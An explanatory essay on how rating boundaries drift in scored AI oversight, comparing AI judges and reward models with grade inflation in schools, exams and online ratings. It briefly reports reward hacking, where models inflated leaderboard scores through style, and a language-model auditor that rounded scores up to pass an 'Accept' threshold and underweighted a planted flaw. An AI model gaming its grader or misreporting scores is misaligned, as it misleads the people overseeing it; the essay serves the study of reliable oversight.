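# Grade inflation and shifting category boundaries in scored AI oversight

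## What a rating boundary is and how it can move

Scored oversight is the practice of supervising an AI system by rating its outputs and acting on the ratings. A person or another AI system grades an output on a fixed scale, and cut-off points on the scale determine whether the developer releases the system, whether a reviewer sees the output, or whether training encourages similar outputs. Schools have used graded scales for much longer, and their average grades can climb for years. The climb alone does not show whether the students got better or the marking got easier. The same uncertainty applies when an AI system's scores rise, and developers often train the system to raise the same score they use to monitor it.

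A rating boundary is the cut-off between two neighbouring categories, so a five-point scale has four. For example, a company might rate a sample of its chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 every month. Managers follow the share of 5s, which count as "excellent", and any answer rated 1 or 2 goes to a human reviewer. Two boundaries therefore have consequences in this company, the one between 4 and 5 and the one between 2 and 3.

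### Policies, graders and training

The chatbot is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the AI model under training or supervision. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, so the same question can get different answers. A measurement is on-policy if it uses outputs from the current policy. Answers saved last spring are no longer on-policy once further training has changed the model.

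The grader is whatever gives the rating. It may be a person, a judge or a reward model. A judge is a language model prompted to rate outputs, usually against written criteria. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an early judge prompt with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length. A reward model learns from human or AI preferences, typically records of which of two answers someone liked better, and then gives any new answer a single number.

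Reinforcement learning uses such numbers to change a model's behaviour. In the loop Lambert describes, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop repeats with new answers, often for thousands of batches.

### The threshold model

A rating is coarser than the quality it records, so two answers can both deserve a 4 although one is plainly better. The usual model treats quality as a continuous number and the boundaries between ratings as cut points along it. In 1969 Samejima published a version for graded categories, the graded response model, which became a standard tool of educational testing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model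 judges, as does *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several judges.

Let q be the quality of an answer. The grader perceives q plus some noise, and the rating is at least k when this sum exceeds the boundary t_k. So t_5 is the level an answer must reach to count as excellent, and t_3 is the level below which it goes to review. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then

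P(rating at least k) = Φ((q − t_k)/σ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The formula holds because the sum exceeds t_k when the noise exceeds t_k − q, and because the bell curve is symmetric, this is as likely as noise below q − t_k. The probability of exactly 4 is the probability of at least 4 minus the probability of at least 5.

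The size of σ says how erratic the grader is. Put t_5 at 1 and σ at 0.5. An answer of quality exactly 1 then has an even chance of a 5, an answer of quality 1.5 has an 84% chance, and an answer of quality 0 has about 2%. With σ at 0.1, the answer of quality 1.5 is practically certain of its 5. (Choi and colleagues use logistic noise, which gives a simpler formula and nearly the same results.)

Each grader has its own boundaries, so *AGORA* fits a separate set for each judge. Human raters also differ in where they put boundaries. *Anchoring Vignettes in the Health and Retirement Study*, a paper about how survey respondents describe limits on their ability to work, gives an example. Ordinary respondents class a person with a certain limitation as having no work disability, while health professionals would call the same person "mildly limited". Both groups see the same q but put the first boundary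 in different places.

### One rise, two explanations

Suppose, ignoring noise, that the quality of the chatbot's answers over a whole month is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the four boundaries lie at −2, −1, 0 and 1. An answer gets a 5 if its quality is above 1, so 15.9% of answers get a 5. Some months later, that share has almost doubled to 30.9%.

Average quality may have risen by 0.5, which puts the boundary half a standard deviation above the mean, with 30.9% of a normal distribution beyond it. Alternatively, the chatbot may not have changed and the boundary may have fallen from 1 to 0.5, which also puts 30.9% of the distribution beyond it. This second possibility is an example of boundary drift, a change over time in the quality an output needs to reach a category. Here it produces score inflation, a rise in ratings that exceeds the rise in quality.

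| Rating | At the start | Mean quality up by 0.5 | All boundaries down by 0.5 | Only the top boundary down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| 2 or below | 15.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

A better chatbot and a uniformly softer grader give the same probabilities in every row, and more data would not distinguish them. The formula depends only on the difference q − t_k, so adding the same amount to every quality and every boundary leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choi and colleagues note this freedom in their own model and remove it by the convention of setting average quality to 0 and its spread to 1. *AGORA* does the same. This convention does not affect comparisons between judges on one set of answers. But if a company reapplied it to each month's ratings, average quality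 would be set to 0 every month, and any real improvement would appear as a fall in the boundaries.

In the last column, the review share stays at 15.9%, so a manager could rule out a general improvement if they were sure that quality keeps its bell shape and spread. There is little reason to be sure of that. A chatbot that learned to turn good answers into excellent ones without improving its weak ones would produce exactly these figures under fixed boundaries.

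Kaplan and Zhao (2025), in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data*, treat the problem in general form, using self-reported health on a scale from "poor" to "excellent" as their example. They write that without some restriction on how far the boundaries differ, no one can tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the underlying distribution or from the boundaries. Even a fairly weak restriction helps. If the company could be certain that no boundary had fallen, then by one of their theorems the rise from 15.9% to 30.9% would prove that quality had gone up at every point between roughly the 69th and the 84th percentile of answers, whatever the shape of the distribution. Kaplan and Zhao think it reasonable to assume stable boundaries when a group rates itself at two dates close together, but that can't be assumed of a grader when the question is whether its standard has changed.

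The missing information has to come from outside the grader's ratings. It can come from reference labels, which are ratings from a more trusted source than the grader, such as an answer key or an expert panel. It can also come from an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of outputs with trusted labels that the grader rates again at intervals.

### What can lie behind a change in the scores

Real improvement means that q rises while the boundaries stay put. It seldom happens without some shift in the boundaries. A mean that rose by 0.3 and a boundary that fell by 0.2 also give 30.9%, in which case the chatbot has improved and its scores are also inflated. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with written criteria, includes a small real example. Its developers trained a model against one judge's scores on instruction-following tasks, and the average score on some 80 validation prompts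 rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They then had the old and new versions answer again and gave the answers to a different judge. The result also suggested improvement but was inconclusive, because both the answers and the judge had changed. The original gain is also slightly overstated, because the developers had used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to keep.

A more lenient grader lowers its boundaries and a stricter one raises them. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model that gives each rater a severity term, which shifts all of that rater's boundaries together. Without it, a system scored by a lenient judge can outrank one scored by a strict judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, two judges tracked human scores equally well but disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.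 Correlation with human scores, the figure people usually quote for a judge, does not measure severity. Language-model judges often err towards leniency. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compared several models with human annotators on whether a document is relevant to a search query, and every model overrated relevance far more often than it underrated it. The models' confidence did not reveal these errors, since on yes-or-no relevance judgements it averaged over 95% for both wrong and right verdicts.

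A grader's ratings can also lose agreement with the intended standard, even if the grader itself stays the same, because the cases it rates have changed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge drift. The study ran judges over streams of 500 chatbot turns that humans had rated from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of scores after turn 214. One judge prompt, tuned on earlier turns, missed the human rating by an average of 0.37 points just before the change and 0.66 just after it, though the prompt had not been edited. After the change it did worse than the untuned prompt. This is evidence that the judge lost the standard, but an average miss does not show whether its ratings ran high or low.

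Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the score through features that the grader rewards but that do not improve the output. In the threshold model, gaming adds to the quality the grader perceives without changing q or the boundaries. Lambert describes a wave of preference-trained models from around 2023 that made large gains on chat leaderboards judged by a language model, but no proportionate gains on tests that are harder to game. Their answers had become longer, with more lists, headings and emojis. Some of these changes may have helped readers (Lambert defends style as part of what makes an answer useful), so gaming is hard to identify from the outputs alone.

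Fitting the threshold model to the ratings does not expose gaming either, because the fitted q summarises whatever the judge responds to consistently, which may differ from what people mean by quality. Choi and colleagues found that the fitted quality of news article summaries rose with human scores. For edited images, it levelled off or fell as human scores rose, and the judges' ratings had close to zero correlation with the human ratings.

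A scale is saturated when nearly all outputs get the same rating, so that it no longer separates them. If the chatbot's average quality reached 3 with the top boundary still at 1, 97.7% of its answers would get a 5. A further improvement of 0.5 would raise that to 99.4%, a gain of less than two percentage points, compared with fifteen for the same improvement from the original starting point. A fall in the boundary would be just as hard to see. Ratings can also lose their spread without any improvement in quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges tend to use only a small range of the available scores. Choi and colleagues discuss a judge that gives only 3s, 4s and 5s on a five-point scale. In the chatbot company, such a judge would never send an answer to review.

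### Drift in both directions

The category for bad outputs can widen as well as shrink, although the phrase "grade inflation" suggests that standards only slip. If the review boundary rises from −1 to −0.5, the share of the original chatbot's answers that go to review grows from 15.9% to 30.9%, even though no answer has become worse. If the chatbot also improves by 0.5, the share stays at 15.9%. The company would see no change in the share and conclude that nothing had happened, even though the chatbot had improved and reviewers were now getting milder cases.

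The review share differs from prevalence, which is the share of rated items that truly belong to a category. Prevalence depends on the chatbot and on a fixed definition of "bad", while the review share also depends on the grader.

In health surveys, different groups can mean different things by "good" and "bad" health. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, a study from Indonesia, explains that poor people may report better health than richer people with an equally severe problem, because they have come to tolerate more illness. Their category of "bad health" is therefore narrower. Older adults likewise apply lower thresholds than younger ones when they call their health good, according to research that Kaplan and Zhao cite. These differences between groups at one time make it plausible that one group's boundaries could move as its circumstances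 change, but they don't show that this happens.

### What depends on a stable category

Release decisions compare a new model with its predecessor or with a fixed bar. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's main alignment evaluation, describes one such procedure. An investigator model probes the system under test in 2,300 sessions, and a judge model scores its behaviour on about 30 dimensions. A lower deception score than last time shows improvement only if the judge still counts the same things as deception. A pass mark can also distort scores near it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a language model audited 23 research packages, and in 17 of them it rounded its overall score up just far enough to reach the "Accept" threshold. It also flagged a planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases but then didn't lower the corresponding score as far as the written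 criteria required, so someone reading only the scores would have missed the flaw.

Inflated scores can cause many wrong decisions at a cut-off even when a grader still ranks outputs sensibly. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers. With direct ratings, a paper that deserved acceptance scored higher than one that deserved rejection about 68% of the time, so the scores were informative. But they were so inflated that the model rejected only 4.3% of the papers that deserved rejection. Its accept-or-reject decisions were correct for 42.2% of papers, while rejecting every paper would have been correct for 60.3%.

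Review queues have the same weakness, but it is harder to see because nobody looks at what the queue leaves out. OpenAI's monitor for its AI agents gives each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes and alerts human investigators to possible anomalies, according to the news report *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. OpenAI also has AI judges search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and finds that these are about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for model behaviour. Suppose the chatbot company rates 10,000 answers a week, and about 1,590 go to review at the start. If all boundaries fall by 0.5, only about 670 do, and about 920 answers a week that would have been reviewed are not. A real improvement in the answers could shorten the queue by the same number, so the queue's length doesn't show whether the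 boundaries have moved.

When a judge's rating is used as the reward in training, the model is trained to produce responses that the judge rates highly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tests a simple version in which a judge rates each response from 1 to 10 and the training algorithm uses that rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, directly as the reward. The choice of judge therefore affects the resulting model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with each of five judges in turn, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the final scores.

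Many training algorithms reward an answer only for beating the average of its batch, so adding the same bonus to every score makes no difference. Lowering a rating boundary can still do harm, because answers that used to get different scores may now get the same one. With the top boundary at 1, an answer of quality 0.7 gets a 4 and an answer of quality 1.3 gets a 5, so training favours the better one. With the boundary at 0.5, both get a 5, and the reward no longer favours either.

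## Telling better work from easier grading: evidence from schools and universities

Universities and exam boards have faced the chatbot company's problem for decades. When grades go up, someone has to work out from other evidence whether the students' work got better. Some of the longest records come from American colleges. Rojstaczer and Healy (2012), in *Where A Is Ordinary*, collected grades from more than 200 of them and found that A's rose from about 15% of letter grades in 1960 to 43% by the late 2000s. The rise came in bursts. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, note that Rojstaczer and Healy found little change in average grades between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, and a significant increase after that.

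The rise has gone further at Harvard. Claybaugh (2025), in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, reports that A's accounted for 24% of grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*, gives yearly figures for the university's philosophy courses, where the share of students with A's rose from 30% in 2015-16 to 66% last year. Two of the ten yearly changes made up most of that rise: 11 points in 2018-19 and 13 points in 2020-21, when Harvard taught remotely. A department's students seldom change that much in a year, so the jumps suggest that the courses or the grading changed.

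Grades can also come down quickly. In the autumn of 2025, the term in which Claybaugh's report appeared, 53.4% of Harvard's grades were A's, according to Fox News, citing the student newspaper. This is a fall of nearly seven points, though only approximately, because it compares one term with a whole academic year. Stricter grading is still a much more plausible explanation than worse students.

### The case that students improved

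A university that attracts more applicants can choose stronger ones. Schools may prepare them better, and lecturers may teach them better. Students may also work harder. Harvard students reported spending 6.30 hours a week on each course outside class in spring 2025, up from 5.55 in spring 2015. But many faculty members believe students work less than before, and those who teach reading-heavy subjects told Claybaugh they have had to cut their reading lists. Longer hours on easier material would not justify higher grades, so the survey doesn't show whether better work explains the rise in grades.

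The old standard may also have been too strict. Durham University says in *Office for Students degree classification data* (2026), a reply to press coverage of its grades, that around 2010-11 its external examiners (academics from elsewhere who check its marking) advised that it could award more first-class degrees. If they were right, Durham's boundary fell towards the correct standard, but a trend in grades can't show which year's standard was correct.

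### The same exam in different years

Denning and colleagues wanted to explain why American college graduation rates had risen. Of the students who entered college in 1991, 52.0% graduated within six years, compared with 59.7% of those who entered in 2010. Most of the factors usually used to explain graduation rates should have lowered them. Students were studying less and doing more paid work, college had become more expensive, and a larger share of young people were enrolling, which would normally bring in weaker students.

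The researchers compared two national surveys of students, one of those due to finish high school in 1992 and one of those due to finish in 2004. The share of college entrants who graduated rose by 3.77 percentage points between the surveys. The researchers' statistical model of who graduates predicted a fall of 1.92 points, based on changes in students' backgrounds, their maths scores before college, the type of college and the number of students per teacher. When they added first-year grades, the rise in grades alone accounted for 3.57 points, or 95% of the increase. Colleges often dismiss students whose grade point average stays below about 2.0 (an A counts as 4 and a fail as 0), so more generous grading can directly keep students enrolled.

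That calculation links grades to graduation but doesn't show why grades rose, since students who learned more would also have got better grades and graduated more often. Denning and colleagues therefore looked at nine large public universities, where average first-year grades rose by 0.019 points a year between 1990 and 2000. When they compared students with the same admission test scores, from the same postal area, at the same university and in the same courses, grades still rose by 0.014 points a year. The characteristics they could observe therefore explained about a quarter of the total rise.

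The paper's best evidence comes from two required science courses at a public liberal arts college. The final exams changed little between 2001 and 2012, and in each course nine of the twelve were identical to another year's exam. Machines or teams of instructors marked them, so one lenient teacher could not easily raise the scores. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by about 0.06 points for each later year of entry, or roughly two thirds of a grade point between the 2001 and 2012 entrants.

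In the threshold model, the exam score stands in for q. Students with equal q got better grades in later years, so the boundaries must have fallen. But the exam counted for only 20 to 26% of the course grade, and later students may have done better on the rest of the work. Conversely, if old exams circulated among students, later students needed less knowledge to get the same score, and the boundaries fell further than the figures indicate. The result comes from two courses at one college, although grades and graduation rates there followed the national pattern.

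### Unexplained first-class degrees in England

Few universities set the same exam twice, so regulators usually have to rely on student characteristics. British universities sort honours degrees into classes, with a "first" at the top. The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, publishes a yearly study of these classes, most recently *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026). At the 142 universities and colleges it covers, the share of graduates with a first rose from 15.8% in 2010-11 to 37.7% in 2020-21, then fell to 28.8% in 2023-24.

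The regulator's model estimates how many firsts there would have been if universities had kept awarding them as they did in 2010-11. It takes into account each graduate's university, subject, age and entry qualifications. It estimates that 17.7% of 2023-24 graduates would have received firsts, which leaves 11.1 percentage points of the actual share unexplained. The Office for Students acknowledges that better teaching could account for this remainder, because the model does not measure teaching quality. It therefore does not treat the remainder as a measure of grade inflation, though people often do.

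Among students who entered university with three D grades at A level (the exams that English students take at about 18), the share with firsts rose from 6.7% to 23.9%. Among those with three A's or better, it rose from 33.7% to 45.0%. If quality within each group follows a bell curve whose mean and spread did not change, the boundary must have dropped by about 0.8 standard deviations for the D-grade entrants and about 0.3 for the A-grade entrants. One drop shared by all universities would not produce both rises. Perhaps universities that admit weaker students loosened their standards more, or perhaps those students gained more from improved teaching.

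The entry grades in the model can be inflated too. Between 2022-23 and 2023-24, the unexplained share of firsts fell by 2.1 points, but the actual share fell by only 0.8. The other 1.3 points came from a rise in the share the model predicted. Many of these graduates had entered university with grades that teachers awarded during the pandemic. If those grades were too generous, the model overestimated the students' ability and treated some inflation as explained.

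Subjects also differ in how they assess students. HEPI's *Ten-year analysis finds striking differences in grade inflation across subject areas* (2026) introduces Freddie Pflanz's study of degree results from 2015 to 2025, which considers assessment methods as one possible cause. Top degrees rose more slowly in economics and physics than in performing arts and computing, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation ‘weaker’ in subjects with more in-person exams* (2026). This fits the idea that exams leave markers less room to be generous. But these subjects also differ in their students and job markets, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing results on a repeated exam.

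### When teachers replaced the exams

The pandemic produced something close to an experiment in England, which cancelled its summer exams in 2020 and 2021 and had schools award the grades instead. Exams returned in 2022, when results were meant to fall roughly midway between those of 2019 and 2021, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records. In 2023 the regulator, Ofqual, returned to a standard close to the pre-pandemic one. In the table, the share of A levels at grade A or above comes from Schools Week's *A-level results 2023* (2023), and the share at grade C or above comes from The Conversation's *Exam results 2023* (2023).

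| Year | Basis of the grades | A or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% | 75.5% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments | 44.3% | 88.2% |
| 2022 | Exams, midpoint standard | 35.9% | 82.1% |
| 2023 | Exams, near the 2019 standard | 26.5% | 75.4% |

The changes at the two boundaries match closely. If attainment follows a bell curve with a fixed mean and spread, the rise in the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 44.3% corresponds to a drop in the A boundary of about 0.53 standard deviations, and the rise at C or above from 75.5% to 88.2% corresponds to a drop in the C boundary of about 0.50. Teachers therefore seem to have been more generous by a similar amount at both levels, as if the whole scale had shifted. A rise of half a standard deviation in every student's attainment would produce the same figures, but that is hard to believe when schools were closed for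 long periods during those two years.

The return to the old figures in 2023 does not independently show that attainment was the same as in 2019, because Ofqual had planned for it. Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023) says that the regulator expected results similar to those of 2019. Ofqual also gave students some protection against the effects of disruption. The 2023 results do show that a regulator can restore boundaries after a period of leniency.

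The share of A's has since crept up to 28.3% (Whittaker, *A-level results 2026*, 2026). In 2025 Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said that the standard had "held constant" since 2023 and attributed that year's rise to a "smaller, smarter cohort", according to The Independent. The Education Policy Institute's *Level 3 results day 2026* (2026) agrees that Ofqual has held A-level standards constant in recent years. That may well be right, but A-levels have no test with repeated questions to check it against.

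### The National Reference Test

There is such a test for 16-year-olds. They take exams called GCSEs, graded from 9 (the highest) to 1, with 4 as a standard pass. Exam papers vary in difficulty, so exam boards set new grade boundaries, in marks, every year, partly by keeping results in line with those of earlier cohorts of similar ability. This keeps a hard paper from lowering students' grades, but it can also hide a real improvement. The chatbot company would have the same problem if it reset average quality to zero every month.

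England therefore introduced the National Reference Test in 2017. Each year more than 13,000 students at about 350 schools sit a one-hour test in English or maths a few months before their GCSEs. Burge and Benson (2026) report in *National Reference Test results digest 2026* that each subject has eight test booklets and that every question appears in two of them. Many questions also return from one year to the next. A statistical model related to the threshold model uses the shared questions to place all students since 2017 on one scale of ability.

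The 2017 GCSE results set the grade boundaries on that scale. In maths, 19.9% of students got a grade 7 or above that year, so the analysts find the ability level that the top 19.9% of the 2017 sample exceeded. They then estimate the percentage of students who exceed the same level in each later year. In 2026 it was 23.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.6% to 25.2%. The percentage at or above the grade 4 boundary was 71.6%, not significantly different from 70.7% in 2017.

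Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) concludes that the improvement at grade 7 was genuine. The regulator told exam boards to take it into account, and they set lower mark boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have. The aim was to keep the standard the same, although lower boundaries may look like inflation. If the boards had held the share of high grades steady while students improved, each grade would have required more ability than before.

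Before acting, Ofqual looked for other explanations. Results usually dip in the first year of a new exam and then recover as teachers get used to it, which Ofqual calls the sawtooth effect. The current GCSEs were new in 2017, so Ofqual expected some later improvement and made no change in 2019. It made none in 2024 or 2025 either, because it wanted to see a sustained trend. Students don't get a grade for the reference test, so they might not try hard. Those who sat it in 2026 reported less effort than those who sat it in 2017, but less effort can't explain a rise in maths results.

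The maths trend is less steady than Ofqual's account suggests. The grade 7 figure reached 24.4% in 2020, fell to 21.9% in 2021 and was only 20.0% in 2023. In English, the share at grade 4 or above was 69.9% in 2017 and has stayed between 65.1% and 66.9% since 2022. That shortfall looks at least as steady as the gain in maths, but Ofqual did not adjust the English boundaries. It judged that the decline was not yet clear and sustained, and it thinks lower motivation explains some but not most of it. If the test is right and the boards have kept the share of students at grade 4 near its 2017 level, some students who now get a 4 would have missed it in 2017, and the standard has fallen even though grades have not risen.

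The maths results make a large general improvement in 2021 even less likely. The share at grade 4 or above fell from 74.5% in 2020 to 70.2% in 2021, when teachers set the GCSE grades, though English held up better. This evidence is indirect, because the students were two years younger than those who took A levels.

A fixed test also needs checking. In 2026 the analysts stopped using two English questions to link the years because the markers had applied a different standard to one, and recent news events may have influenced students' answers to the other. An anchor set for an AI grader could fail similarly if the people who supply its trusted labels change their standard.

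### Why graders become generous

Instructors have their own reasons to raise grades. Students rate their teachers, and the ratings can affect jobs and promotion. Denning and colleagues cite two studies in which instructors who gave higher grades received better ratings. At Harvard, which made the ratings compulsory in 2008, an internal analysis found that grades predict ratings only slightly and workload does not predict them at all. But Claybaugh reports that faculty still believe lenient grading improves their ratings. That belief can lead them to raise grades even if it is wrong.

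Departments also compete for students, because enrolment brings teaching jobs and sometimes new posts. Denning and colleagues cite two studies of how grades affect students' choices. One, on Wellesley College's limit on average grades, found that departments with higher grades attract more students. The other found that when Cornell University published the average grades of its courses, students moved towards leniently graded ones. One Harvard professor described the result as "a race to the bottom". An instructor who is alone in keeping the old standard loses students and looks harsh next to colleagues. About half of the faculty Harvard surveyed said they could not give the grades that students had earned.

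Other causes have little to do with self-interest. Harvard urged its faculty to remember that some students arrive less prepared and that many are under stress, and some instructors responded by grading more gently. Many also replaced large exams with frequent small assignments, which may help students learn but tend to reward effort more than mastery. This switch changes what the grade measures, so grades can rise even if no instructor grades any given piece of work more leniently.

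Denning and colleagues suspect that pressure on colleges to improve graduation rates also played a part, since relaxing standards costs almost nothing. Graduation rates rose mainly at public colleges, where governments had tied more of the funding to those rates. But grades rose at every type of college except for-profit ones, so funding rules can't be the whole explanation.

### A school, its employers and a weak year

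A school may inflate grades even if no student complains. Chan, Hao and Suen (2007), in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, model a school that knows how good its graduates are and wants them to get good jobs. Employers see the grades but do not know how many strong students the school had that year, so a large number of A's could mean a good cohort or lenient grading.

Suppose a school has 100 graduates a year. In a strong year 60 of them are strong and 40 weak, and in a weak year 30 are strong and 70 weak. The two kinds of year are equally likely. A strong graduate is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and a weak one $50,000, and employers pay what they expect a graduate to be worth.

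If the school grades honestly, it gives 60 A's in a strong year and 30 in a weak one. Employers can trust every A, and total pay is $8 million in a strong year and $6.5 million in a weak one. But if the school gives 60 A's in a weak year, 30 of them to weak students, employers who expect honesty think it is a strong year, and total pay rises to $8 million. Honest grading therefore doesn't last, because the school gains by abandoning it whenever it has a weak year.

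Employers eventually learn that the school gives 60 A's every year. On average, 45 of the 60 students with A's are strong, so employers now pay each student with an A $87,500. Students with B's are still all weak, and employers still pay them $50,000 each. Total pay is 60 × $87,500 + 40 × $50,000, or $7.25 million, in both kinds of year.

| | Honest grading | 60 A's every year |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in a strong year | $8.0 million | $7.25 million |
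| Total pay in a weak year | $6.5 million | $7.25 million |
| Average | $7.25 million | $7.25 million |

On average the school gains nothing. Its weak students earn more in weak years, at the expense of its strong students, who lose $12,500 each every year. But the school can't easily go back to giving fewer A's in weak years. If it gave only 30 in a weak year, employers would recognise the weak year and total pay would drop to $6.5 million. If employers take any number of A's other than 60 as a sign of a weak year, the school does best to keep giving 60.

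Chan, Hao and Suen also explain how inflation spreads. Neighbouring schools often have good and bad years together. If one of them grades honestly, employers take its small number of A's as a sign of a weak year and distrust the other school's 60 A's. Once both schools inflate, employers no longer have that sign. The example explains why grades might be too high, but not why they would keep rising for decades, since the number of A's settles at 60. Grades would keep rising only if something else changed, such as what students and colleagues regard as a normal grade.

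### Ratings that people give in public

Online marketplaces have the same trouble with customer ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied a large website where employers hire and then rate freelancers. The average public rating rose strongly over the years. The site might have attracted better freelancers, so the researchers looked for other signs of employers' satisfaction.

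Employers also left private feedback that freelancers could not see, and those scores did not rise along with the public ratings. Written comments became more positive, but by less than the accompanying star ratings. When the site later began showing summaries of the private feedback to other employers, the private scores began to rise too. This is the most telling result, because the audience had changed while the freelancers and employers were largely the same.

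The researchers attribute the rise in ratings to employers not wanting to harm the people they rate. How much a rating harms someone depends on what others get. When most freelancers have five stars, a freelancer with four can lose work, so a considerate employer gives five. This raises the average further and makes four stars even more harmful. Unlike the process in the school example, this one can keep pushing ratings up until nearly everyone is at the top of the scale.

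### Which causes reach AI graders

Two of the causes in this section, the fear of bad evaluations and the wish to be kind, can affect an AI grading scheme only through people. A frozen reward model, one whose parameters no longer change, has neither motive, and complaints do not lower its boundaries. Human raters may feel some pressure to be lenient, for example if a company checks their ratings against those of their colleagues, so that a strict rater stands out. Kindness is probably a weaker motive than on the freelancing site, since nobody loses a job over a low rating for a chatbot's answer. It could matter more if the raters know the team whose product they are rating.

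Changing what a grade measures can also raise scores in AI oversight. If a company replaces hard test questions with easier ones, scores go up whichever grader it uses, as grades may have done when Harvard instructors replaced exams with small assignments.

The signalling model also applies, with the developer as the school and its customers as the employers. A developer that picks its own judge and publishes the scores knows more than its customers about how strict that judge is. Customers who see a high score can't tell whether it comes from a good system or a lenient judge. They may learn to discount such scores, but then a developer that grades honestly looks worse than its rivals.

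Competition can likewise raise scores through the choice of grader. Two judges can track human scores equally well and still differ widely in severity, as those in the audit of essay scoring did. A team whose release depends on the average score could pick the more lenient judge and truthfully say that it was just as accurate as the other by the usual measure.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the chatbot company tries five judges whose top boundaries average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and keeps the one that gives the highest scores. The most lenient of the five will typically have its boundary at about 0.65. It would rate about 26% of the original chatbot's answers as excellent, compared with 15.9% under a boundary of 1. This could happen even if all five judges were frozen throughout, so checking the chosen judge against its own earlier ratings would reveal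 nothing. The company would notice the difference only if it had the old and new judges rate the same answers.

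## Using human raters when bad outputs become rare

A company that distrusts its AI judge can ask people to rate the same answers. But people's boundaries for what counts as bad can shift too, and the improvement the company wants to measure may shift them, because raters see fewer bad answers as a chatbot gets better. Psychologists have found that people can react in two opposite ways when a category becomes rare. They may begin to count milder cases as bad, which widens the category, or they may become reluctant to call anything bad and miss more of the bad cases that remain.

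The first shift hides part of the chatbot's improvement. The second exaggerates the improvement and lets more bad answers through.

### Blue dots and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the widening with coloured dots. In Study 1, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 dots as blue or not blue, seeing them one at a time for half a second each. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. In one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. In the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from dot 351 onwards. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

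The group with a constant mix judged the colours at the end as it had at the start. In the other group, students began to call dots in the middle of the range blue, including colours they had called "not blue" in the first 200 trials. Levari and colleagues called this effect "prevalence-induced concept change" and varied the conditions in six more studies.

| Study | Condition | Participants | Coefficient |
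|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue dots fall from 50% to 6% | 21 | 12.50 |
| 2 | Same, with a warning that blue dots will become rarer | 39 | 21.74 |
| 3 | Same as Study 1, no instruction | 91 in all | 21.98 |
| 3 | With an instruction to be consistent | | 27.84 |
| 3 | With the instruction and a possible $10 bonus | | 15.34 |
| 4 | Gradual fall | 37 in all | 15.92 |
| 4 | Abrupt fall | | 15.26 |
| 5 | Blue dots rise from 6% to 50% | 22 | −8.13 |
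| 6 | Threatening faces fall from 50% to 6% | 48 | 4.84 |
| 7 | Unethical proposals fall from 33% to 4% | 84 | 5.10 |

The coefficients come from a statistical model of the odds that a participant says "blue" (or "threat", or "reject"). A coefficient of zero would mean that judgements shifted over time in the same way whether or not the mix changed. The coefficient in Study 5 is negative because the category narrowed, with students calling fewer dots blue once blue dots had become common. The coefficients don't measure how far a boundary moved. Because the studies differ in length and materials, only coefficients from the same study are directly comparable.

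Study 3 is the most relevant to anyone hoping to solve the problem with better instructions. Telling students to judge a dot as they had judged it before did not help, and the coefficient was even larger than without the instruction. Adding a bonus for the five most consistent students made the coefficient about 30% smaller than with no instruction, but a clear shift remained. A bigger reward might reduce it further, but it can't make people consistent with a standard they no longer remember.

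The task in Study 7 is the most similar to rating a chatbot's answers. Students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical by averaging ratings from several hundred people online. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would get a plant that causes itching and be told that it relieves itching. When unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones than at the start, while students who saw a constant mix did not. The later verdicts were not necessarily worse, because ethical questions have no agreed correct answers to check them against. But a company that compares this month's rejections with last year's needs raters to have applied the same standard in both.

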